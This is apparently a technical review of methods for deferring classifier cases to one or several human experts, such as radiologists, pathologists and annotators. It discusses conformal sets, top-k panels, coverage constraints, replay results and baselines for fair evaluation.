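Verma and colleagues want the set to include the best expert, meaning the one most likely to be right, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. But the records only show who was right on each case, so the procedure instead guarantees that, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of deferred cases, the set includes everyone who would answer correctly. This implies a slightly weaker guarantee for the best expert. If the best expert is right at least 80% of the time on every kind of deferred case and ε is 0.1, the set leaves them out on at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% of those cases.

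The guarantee is an average over cases, so it can fail badly for a particular group. In the clinic with three radiologists, infants' films make up 15 of every 40 deferred films. The sets could leave out a correct reader on more than a quarter of the infants' films and still meet the 10% limit, as long as they never did so for adults. The guarantee also assumes that new deferred cases resemble the held-out ones. It does not ensure that the vote is right, since a set that contains every correct expert may contain even more who are wrong. Verma and colleagues point out that a useless procedure can also satisfy such a guarantee by returning every expert 90% of the time and none otherwise.

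### Why the first sets are too large

Suppose two experts always recognise a picture and the other eight guess among ten labels, so each guesser is right 10% of the time. Leaving out one guesser uses up the whole 10% allowance, and the set therefore has to contain nine of the ten experts.

The running total can enlarge the set further. If the cut-off is 2.7 and a new picture has one expert at 0.9 and nine at 0.1, the total reaches only 1.8, so all ten experts receive a picture that only one of them is likely to recognise.

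The regularised version judges each expert separately. It includes expert j if

α̂_j(x) + b · (α̂_j(x) − κ) > 1 − ℓ

Here κ is a level that the estimates for correct experts seldom fall below, b sets how strongly the rule penalises estimates under κ, and a larger ℓ includes more experts. Solving for α̂_j(x) reduces the rule to a cut-off on estimated competence at (1 − ℓ + b · κ) / (1 + b). The researchers used 30% of the deferred held-out cases to choose κ and b, picking the b that gave the smallest sets, and used the rest to set ℓ.

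The requirement is also more lenient. On average, the sets may leave out at most a share ε of the experts who were right. Leaving out a lucky guesser no longer counts as a complete failure, but as a third of one if two reliable experts were also right, and as a tenth if nine were. With 99 held-out cases and ε = 0.1, the correction for sample size lowers the permitted average to 9.1%.

Verma and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, who always recognised some categories and either guessed or were always wrong on the rest. The first version returned too many experts, especially when the unreliable ones guessed. The regularised version returned sets close in size to the number of reliable experts. When only one or two experts were reliable, a majority vote in these sets was right about 90% of the time, against less than 80% for a vote among the five highest-ranked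 experts. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods did equally well, because three votes are a majority of five.

This is good evidence against fixed panels but weaker evidence for panels in general, because the test did not include the obvious alternative of asking a single expert when only that expert can recognise the picture.

### Choosing whose votes to count

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses a conformal list of labels to select among human votes. Every expert first gives an answer. For each label on the list, the system uses the experts' past confusions to estimate how strongly each answer supports that label. It picks the label with the most combined support and keeps only the experts whose answers make that label more likely than not. Those experts answer again, choosing only from the list, and the majority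 decides. Since the system selected them for supporting the same label, the second vote will usually confirm it.

In a simulation based on confusions in the human answers of CIFAR-10H, five experts reached 98.1% to 98.5% accuracy with three classifiers. A single expert was right 95.2% of the time, and earlier methods for combining people with a classifier reached at most 97.9%. The selected experts also did better than a vote among all five. However, a simple majority of five readers who were each right 95.2% of the time and made independent mistakes would be right about 99.9% of the time. Either the answers in the test were far from independent, or the procedure loses much of the benefit of five opinions. Paat and Shen assume independence in their derivation but acknowledge that it may not hold, because experts can influence one another.

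The method suits organisations that already collect several opinions on each case. It saves no reading time, because all five experts have to read a case before the system decides whose answers to use.

### Asking the k highest-ranked experts

A router can also choose a panel before anyone reads the case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, train it to rank the classifier and all the experts, and then consult the first k. Let c_i be the cost of option i on a training case, including both its error and its price, and let q_i be its share of a softmax over all the options. The loss is

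−Σ_i (Σ_{r≠i} c_r) · log q_i

Each option's weight is the sum of the other options' costs, so lower-cost options get larger weights. When the loss is minimised, the shares follow the order of the average weights and so rank the options from lowest to highest expected cost. The loss does not depend on the panel size, k, so an organisation can train the router once and change k later. In the version that trains the classifier jointly, each label is a separate option, and selecting it counts as a vote for that label.

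This ranking minimizes the sum of the members' individual costs, but it doesn't always select the group with the most accurate majority vote. Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time but all make the same mistakes, while three others are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently. If all six charge the same price, the router picks the first three, whose majority vote is right 90% of the time. The majority vote of the other three would be right 93.9% of the time.

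The summed cost cannot determine the panel size either, because adding a member never lowers it. The adaptive version therefore trains a second network to choose the panel size, k, for each case. With the ranking fixed, training tries every panel size on each case, checks the combined answer against the true label and adds a charge for the panel's total price. The network learns which size gives the lowest total of error and charge. The members' answers can count equally or in proportion to the router's softmax shares. The researchers also report a third measure, which counts a panel as right if any member is right. A clinic could not achieve that accuracy in practice, because it would have to know which member to believe.

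The tests used simulated experts for the CIFAR photographs and trained networks for house numbers and house prices, with no human participants. On CIFAR-10, six simulated experts were each right 94% of the time on five of the ten categories and guessed on the others. The adaptive version reached 95.53% accuracy by majority vote, with an average consultation penalty of 0.192 per picture. The best fixed panel size reached 94.7% with a penalty of 0.199.

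Each expert costs 0.03 to 0.05, so 0.192 per picture covers about five opinions. If every category has at least one specialist, a router that always found one would be right 94% of the time and cost at most 0.05 per picture. The panel's additional 1.5 points of accuracy would then cost at least 0.14 more, which is far more than they are worth if prices and errors have the same units. The test therefore supports adapting the panel size more strongly than it supports using a panel at all.

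In the house-price test, six networks had each learned from a different region of California. Averaging the predictions of an adaptive panel gave an error of 8.53, compared with 10.08 for a panel of fixed size. Larger panels could do worse because they included networks that had learned little about the region. On house numbers, the best single network was right 66.7% of the time, and the adaptive panels were right 71.6% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues found no such harm from large panels on CIFAR-100, where each simulated expert was highly accurate on 55 of the 100 categories.

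### Combining one expert's answer with the classifier's

Deferral normally discards the classifier's output when a person takes over, although that output can still be useful. Suppose the classifier assigns equal probability to two of three skin conditions and correctly rules out the third. A dermatologist is right 80% of the time and divides the remaining answers equally between the two wrong conditions, so 10% of the time the dermatologist names the condition that the classifier ruled out. If the system picks one of the other two at random in those cases, it is right half the time, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 85%.

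When there are only two labels and the probabilities are exact, combining an expert's answer with the classifier's prediction is no better than choosing between them, unless the expert is wrong so often that the opposite of their answer is the best guess. For a given x, the system can either follow the expert or always give the classifier's label, and the optimal rule already chooses the better option. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves a related limit for two labels. If a combined probability stays between the members' own probabilities, it cannot beat the best member on each case, chosen with hindsight. Trained models only estimate these probabilities, so combining may still correct some of their mistakes.

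In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the router choose among 2J + 1 options for J experts: the classifier alone, any one expert alone, or the classifier combined with any one expert. No case goes to two people. For the combined options, another network takes the classifier's probabilities, the expert's answer and the number identifying the expert, and produces new probabilities. It can therefore learn, for example, that a certain pathologist's "benign" is less reliable than their "malignant".

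Training minimises the average loss across the options, weighted by the probability the router gives each one. This alone would send nearly every case to a person, so the researchers set a minimum coverage, which is a target for the router's average probability of choosing "classifier alone". If the average falls below the target, they add a penalty equal to the squared shortfall times a weight that grows during training. For example, a target of 40% and an average of 30% give a squared shortfall of 0.01.

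A router could meet this target without keeping any cases. If it gave the classifier a probability of 0.4 and one expert 0.6 on every case, the classifier's average would be 40%, but all of them would go to the expert. On the Galaxy Zoo test images, the router's average probability for the classifier did match the coverage.

Zhang and colleagues tested their system with simulated experts on CIFAR-100, skin lesions and galaxies, and with recorded human answers on colon tissue, mouse bone and chest X-rays. It was more accurate than five earlier methods at every coverage level on all six datasets. Three of the five were designed for a single expert and learned from one randomly chosen expert's answer to each image, so they could not exploit differences between experts. Verma and colleagues' method can exploit those differences, and it came close on colon tissue, where one of the three pathologists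 agrees with the reference label 99% of the time. The gap widened after the researchers removed that pathologist.

They also removed each kind of human involvement in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over coverage levels.

| Options available to the router | Galaxies, simulated experts | Mouse bone, human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, expert alone, or both together | 93.57 | 85.27 |
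| Classifier alone, or together with an expert | 92.80 | 84.45 |
| Classifier alone, or expert alone | 92.37 | 84.05 |

Adding the combined options to ordinary deferral improved results by 1.2 points on both datasets. The gain is modest but takes no extra human time, because the same single expert reads the case either way.

Adding experts helped only while they brought new knowledge. On CIFAR-100, each simulated expert always recognised six or seven of the 20 broad categories. Adding a third expert improved accuracy considerably, because three could cover all the categories between them. Beyond that, accuracy soon levelled off, even with 50 experts.

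### Further information for the chosen expert

A clinic can also spend money on information instead of another reader, such as a blood test for the radiologist who has the case. In their work on buying advice, Montreuil and colleagues choose the expert and the source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. They show that training these two choices by multiplying their separate losses can pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert 1 has a total cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. But with exponential losses, the product gives expert 1 a score of 2 · √(0.10 · 0.90) = 0.60 and expert 2 a score of 0.40, where lower is better. Expert 1 scores worse because of the high cost with advice, even though the best choice doesn't use advice. Their alternative method estimates how often each pair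 of expert and source is wrong when a fixed reference expert is right, and how often when that expert is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the pair is wrong 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 20% of the time. The reference expert's answer is available on every training case, so cases without the paid information still improve the estimate. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, with models as the experts, this method had a lower average cost than a standard loss over all the pairs at every advice fee. The differences were small, such as 0.576 against 0.584 at one fee in the fact-checking test.

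## What tests with real human judgements show

Choosing among several people helps only if they differ in ways a router can learn. In published tests, researchers get the people's answers in three ways. In a simulation, a program generates each expert's answers from a rule, such as "right on 75% of melanomas". In a replay, people have already labelled the cases, and researchers work out how the system would have scored if each case had gone to the person the router chose. In a live test, the router sends new cases to people, who answer them.

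Most published results come from simulations, including the fraud-review tests of Alves and colleagues and the photo tests of Mao and colleagues. Replays of real human judgements are rarer, and most involve few people.

### What simulated experts leave out

A simulated expert usually has a fixed accuracy for each category. In one test in *When More Experts Hurt*, each expert is right on 88% of photographs of five dog breeds and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and guesses on everything else. Such an expert is as accurate on blurred photographs of poodles as on sharp ones, whereas a person and the classifier would both be less accurate on the blurred ones.

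Simulating experts without accounting for case difficulty makes deferral look more useful than it is. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the classifier is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. A person is right on 93% of the easy cases and 75% of the hard ones, or 84% overall. Deferring the hard half to this person raises system accuracy to 85%. A simulated expert that is right 84% of the time regardless of difficulty would raise it to 89.5%, almost double the gain.

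Simulated experts also tend to have sharply separated specialties, which are easy for a router to find. Hemmer and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy on tweets depended on the dialect, and others who always recognised about 70 of the 100 categories of photographs in CIFAR-100 and guessed on the rest. Their system beat the best single expert by an average of 7.9% on the tweets and 19.7% on the photographs. With recorded answers from radiologists, the same method gained only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers point out that they had designed the simulated experts' skill to depend on the content of a case, but didn't know beforehand how strongly radiologists' skill would depend on it.

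Some simulations are more realistic. Alves and colleagues simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of the application. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated experts' wrong answers stayed within the correct broad category, so an expert might mistake one kind of tree for another but not for a fish. But in every simulation, the researchers decide how much the experts differ, which determines how much a router can gain.

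### Chest X-rays read by identified radiologists

The replay by Hemmer and colleagues is especially informative because its records identify each reader and include adjudicated labels. The dataset has 4,374 chest X-rays, each read by three of 22 radiologists. The task was to recognise airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, which was present in 49.5% of cases.

To replay a choice between two readers, the researchers needed films that both had read. They found four suitable pairs, made up of six radiologists, and each pair shared more than 800 films. No third reader had enough films in common with any pair. The researchers trained and tested the system by tenfold cross-validation, repeated five times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

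| Pair | Classifier alone | Random reader | Best reader | Router without classifier | Router with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.13 | 89.52 | 95.34 | 95.34 | 95.45 |
| 2 | 84.70 | 89.05 | 91.01 | 91.08 | 91.72 |
| 3 | 84.59 | 88.45 | 88.84 | 88.33 | 90.36 |
| 4 | 83.63 | 87.20 | 91.31 | 91.29 | 91.51 |

The full system beat a random reader by 1.9 to 5.9 points and the best reader by 0.1 to 1.5 points. On 800 films, the gain over the best reader amounts to between about one and twelve films. The published standard errors of around 0.1 points reflect variation between training runs, so they understate how much the result could change with other films.

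Most of the system's gain over random assignment came from knowing which reader was better overall. The gain averaged 3.7 points across the four pairs, and sending every film to the better reader in each pair would have gained 3.1. But that reader would have had to read every film, whereas the system left some to the classifier.

The router without a classifier had to choose one of the two radiologists for every film. It did no better than always choosing the better radiologist, with differences of 0.00, +0.07, −0.51 and −0.02 points. The gain over the better radiologist therefore came from adding the classifier, not from matching films to radiologists. In the first pair, the classifier was right on 97.7% of the films the system left to it, while a classifier trained alone was right on 83.1% of all films.

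This is weak evidence that radiologists have no specialties. The router trained on about 560 films per pair, or 70% of the data. If a reader were unusually good at a kind of film that made up a tenth of these, the router would have about 56 examples of it, and an accuracy of 90% on 56 films has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The test also covered only one finding, and radiologists' relative skill may change more between a chest film and a brain scan than between two chest films.

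In all four pairs, an older method by Keswani and colleagues was less accurate than sending every case to the best reader.

Zhang and colleagues used the same X-rays with three "experts" who were right about 89%, 94% and 80% of the time. Each expert must combine answers from several people, since no three of the 22 radiologists had read enough of the same films for the earlier replay. The test labels also came from a majority vote instead of adjudication. Their system's lead over earlier methods on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose between individual radiologists.

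### How much experts differ

The gap in overall accuracy between experts varies widely from team to team. A reader chosen at random from a pair has roughly the pair's average accuracy, so the table above implies gaps of about 12, 4, 1 and 8 points within the four pairs. In Chaoyang, the colon tissue dataset, the most accurate pathologist is about 8 points ahead of the second and 11 ahead of the third. The eight annotators of MiceBone, a dataset of microscope images of mouse bone, all have accuracies between 84% and 86%.

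A large overall gap does not by itself make a router useful, because a manager could find the better reader from a simple table of past results. If J experts have enough time for every case, choosing among them case by case improves on the best single expert by

E[max_j α_j(x)] − max_j E[α_j(x)]

This gain is zero if the same person is best on every kind of case, even if that person leads by 12 points. If a colleague who is weaker overall is 10 points better on a tenth of the cases, the gain is one point. The gain cannot exceed the best expert's error rate, so if the best expert is a pathologist who matches the reference 99% of the time, perfect routing would add at most one point.

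Researchers have measured individual clinicians' overall accuracy much more often than how that accuracy varies between types of case. *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes attempts to adapt a deferral system to individual people. With real experts, adaptation did not consistently improve the model that predicts the person's answers, but when it did, the whole system could improve too. As with the chest X-rays, differences between individuals may exist, but they are hard to learn from the available records.

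### Mouse bone and colon tissue

The most direct test of larger teams uses the MiceBone and Chaoyang datasets. *When More Experts Hurt* compares Verma and colleagues' softmax and one-vs-all losses with PiCCE, which modifies both losses to reward only the highest-scoring correct expert on each case. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over three runs, and, in parentheses, the percentage of cases the classifier kept.

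| Data and team | Softmax | One-vs-all | PiCCE, softmax | PiCCE, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone, 2 annotators | 15.2 (61) | 14.9 (72) | 15.2 (69) | 14.1 (83) |
| Mouse bone, 8 annotators | 16.7 (44) | 16.7 (58) | 13.4 (61) | 13.0 (60) |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists | 1.3 (54) | 1.5 (32) | 1.2 (63) | 1.5 (38) |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists and 6 simulated experts | 3.4 (41) | 2.5 (13) | 2.0 (51) | 1.0 (20) |

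On the mouse bone images, systems trained with the older losses made more mistakes with eight annotators than with two, although adding experts can never make the optimal rule less accurate. With PiCCE, the larger team led to fewer mistakes. The gap of 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 52 to 57 of the 1,543 test images, too many to be explained by a few unusual ones.

The deferral methods were little or no more accurate than a single annotator. With eight annotators, the older losses gave an accuracy of 83.3%, lower than the 84% to 86% that Zhang and colleagues report for the individual annotators. PiCCE reached 87.0%, slightly above that range, but in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on this dataset, one annotator was right on 87.6% of the test images. PiCCE's main benefit on mouse bone is therefore that it is about as accurate as a good annotator while sending only 40% of the images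 to people.

It is also unclear whether the eight annotators are eight different people. According to *When More Experts Hurt*, 79 annotators contributed to the dataset and eight of them labelled every image. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) gives a total of four, made up of three hired workers and one specialist. If four is right, some of the eight sets of labels must come from the same person labelling the images again, and a router can gain little by choosing between two sets from one person.

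Another difficulty is that the reference label is the annotators' own majority vote. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) lists MiceBone among the datasets that are difficult even for people, because a single annotation matches the majority less than 85% of the time. Some of these mismatches reflect ambiguous images rather than a lack of skill. If an image divides the annotators 60 to 40, an average annotator will be "wrong" 40% of the time, and a router cannot learn which annotator to ask.

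The colon tissue results need even more caution because only two of the experts are real. The researchers left out the pathologist who is right 99% of the time and added two, four or six simulated experts modelled on the other two, so six of the eight experts in the largest test are simulated.

The error rates, 1.2% to 1.5%, are also surprisingly low. The two pathologists match the reference label on 87% and 91% of images, and Nguyen and colleagues' system, with the same two people, was right about 90% of the time. The difference suggests an easier set of test images. Zhang and colleagues explain that they divided the data differently because Chaoyang's original test set contains only images on which all three pathologists agreed. On that set, both pathologists are right on every image by definition, so sending everything to either of them would give an error rate of zero. The researchers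 who tested PiCCE do not state which test set they used, but their figures fit the original one much better. If they did use it, every mistake in the test with two pathologists came from the classifier, and the test could not show whether the router chose the right pathologist.

### Everyday photographs with many annotators

CIFAR-10H has far more human answers than the medical datasets, about 51 for each of its 10,000 photographs. But each worker labelled only about 200 photographs, so two workers have on average about four in common, which is too few to simulate a choice between specific workers from their recorded answers.

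Montreuil and colleagues therefore drew 5, 10 or 20 of the recorded answers for each photograph and treated the first answer as expert 1, the second as expert 2, and so on. Expert 1 may be a different worker on every photograph. They trained simple linear routers on top of a fixed image network and repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Method | System accuracy, 5 slots | 10 slots | 20 slots |
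|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Softmax | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| One-vs-all | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.960 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| PiCCE, softmax | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Linear loss of Mao and colleagues | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Decoupled loss | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

The decoupled loss, which trains the classifier and each expert's estimate as separate tasks, did best. Every other method except the linear loss came within about one point of it, and results varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points between seeds. All the methods did much better than the classifier alone, but so would deferring every photograph to a random slot, which would give an accuracy of about 0.95 because the average worker is right about 95% of the time. The routers beat that policy by at most about one point of accuracy, though they also save human work. Compared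 with each of the other learned methods, the decoupled loss deferred less in at least 44 of 45 runs, which covered five different draws of answers.

Adding slots did not help because, on any given photograph, each slot is a random draw from the same 51 or so answers. All slots are therefore equally likely to be right, and it makes no difference which one the router picks. The experiment can test how well the router decides whether to defer, but not how well it chooses among experts.

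Gao and colleagues faced a similar limit because their 18 workers had not all labelled the same cases. They treated the workers as one group and, for each deferred case, drew a random worker from those who had labelled it. Recorded judgements can be used to test a choice between specific people only if those people judged the same cases, and few datasets meet this condition.

### What replay cannot show

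None of the works named so far reports a live test in which a router sent new cases to particular clinicians or annotators. Hospitals or companies may have run such tests without publishing them, but the published evidence for routing among people comes from simulations and replays.

A replay assumes that people would have given the same answers if the router had sent them the cases, but this may not hold. A radiologist who knows that the classifier was unsure may look longer at the film, or may become too ready to see disease. The people who labelled the archived images had no such signal. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) partly addresses this by using the recorded answers of 227 radiologists on 324 chest X-rays. For each case, the system can choose the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist assisted by the AI. Such records show how people's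 answers change with AI assistance, but not how they change when a router has selected the case.

Routing also changes the mix of cases each person sees. About half of the X-rays in the replay showed airspace opacity, which Zhang and colleagues chose for that even balance. In a clinic where one film in twenty shows the disease, a router might keep the clear films and send a reader mostly suspicious ones. This would change the reader's sense of how common the disease is, which could affect their accuracy.

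Replays also leave out fatigue, because the recorded answers stay the same however many cases the router sends to one person. The mammography study found an 11-point morning decline in specificity. If fatigue reduced overall accuracy by even a tenth of that, the loss could outweigh the 0.6-point average gain over the best reader in the four radiologist pairs.

These effects can improve or worsen people's judgements. People may do better on deferred cases because they have fewer cases and more time for each. Only a live test can measure the net effect. For example, a hospital could randomly assign each new case to the router or to its usual procedure, then check the answers against later diagnoses.

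Such a trial would have to be large if the expected gain is small. It would need about 12,000 films in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 91% to 92% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement from 87% to 92% would take about 600 in each group. A trial against random assignment is therefore feasible in a single department, while a trial against the best reader would probably need several hospitals.

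### Baselines for a fair test

A test of a router should compare it with at least four simpler policies:

- **Best single expert.** One person answers every case. A router that does worse than this has no advantage in accuracy, though it may still save work.
- **Random expert.** Whoever is free takes the case, as happens in many workplaces.
- **Threshold with a random expert.** The system defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident and sends them to anyone available.
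- **Threshold with separate expert choice.** The same threshold decides which cases to defer, and a separately trained model of the experts' competence decides who gets them.

The two threshold policies defer the same cases, so comparing them shows how much the choice of person adds. Comparing the second threshold policy with the full router shows whether it also helps to use the experts' records to learn when to defer.

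Hemmer and colleagues included the best reader and a random reader but no threshold. The main comparisons on mouse bone, colon tissue and CIFAR-10H include none of the four policies. These comparisons are mainly between learned methods, so they can show which loss is better but not whether an organisation needs a learned router.

A baseline that always uses the best single expert must choose that expert from training data. On Nguyen and colleagues' mouse bone images, the annotator who was most accurate in training scored about three points below the best annotator on the test set. Choosing the expert after the test would make the baseline look stronger than any policy a manager could have followed.

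All the policies should also defer the same share of cases, except the single-expert and random-expert policies, which send every case to a person. Researchers often arrange this by ranking all the test cases by deferral score and deferring the highest-scoring ones until they reach the desired share. Zhang and colleagues object that a working system has to decide on each case as it arrives, without seeing the rest. They also found that their own method produced quite different accuracy curves depending on the share it was trained for, so a researcher could report whichever curve looked best. Setting the threshold on separate validation cases and keeping it fixed during testing avoids both problems. Researchers should then report the share of test cases that actually went to people.
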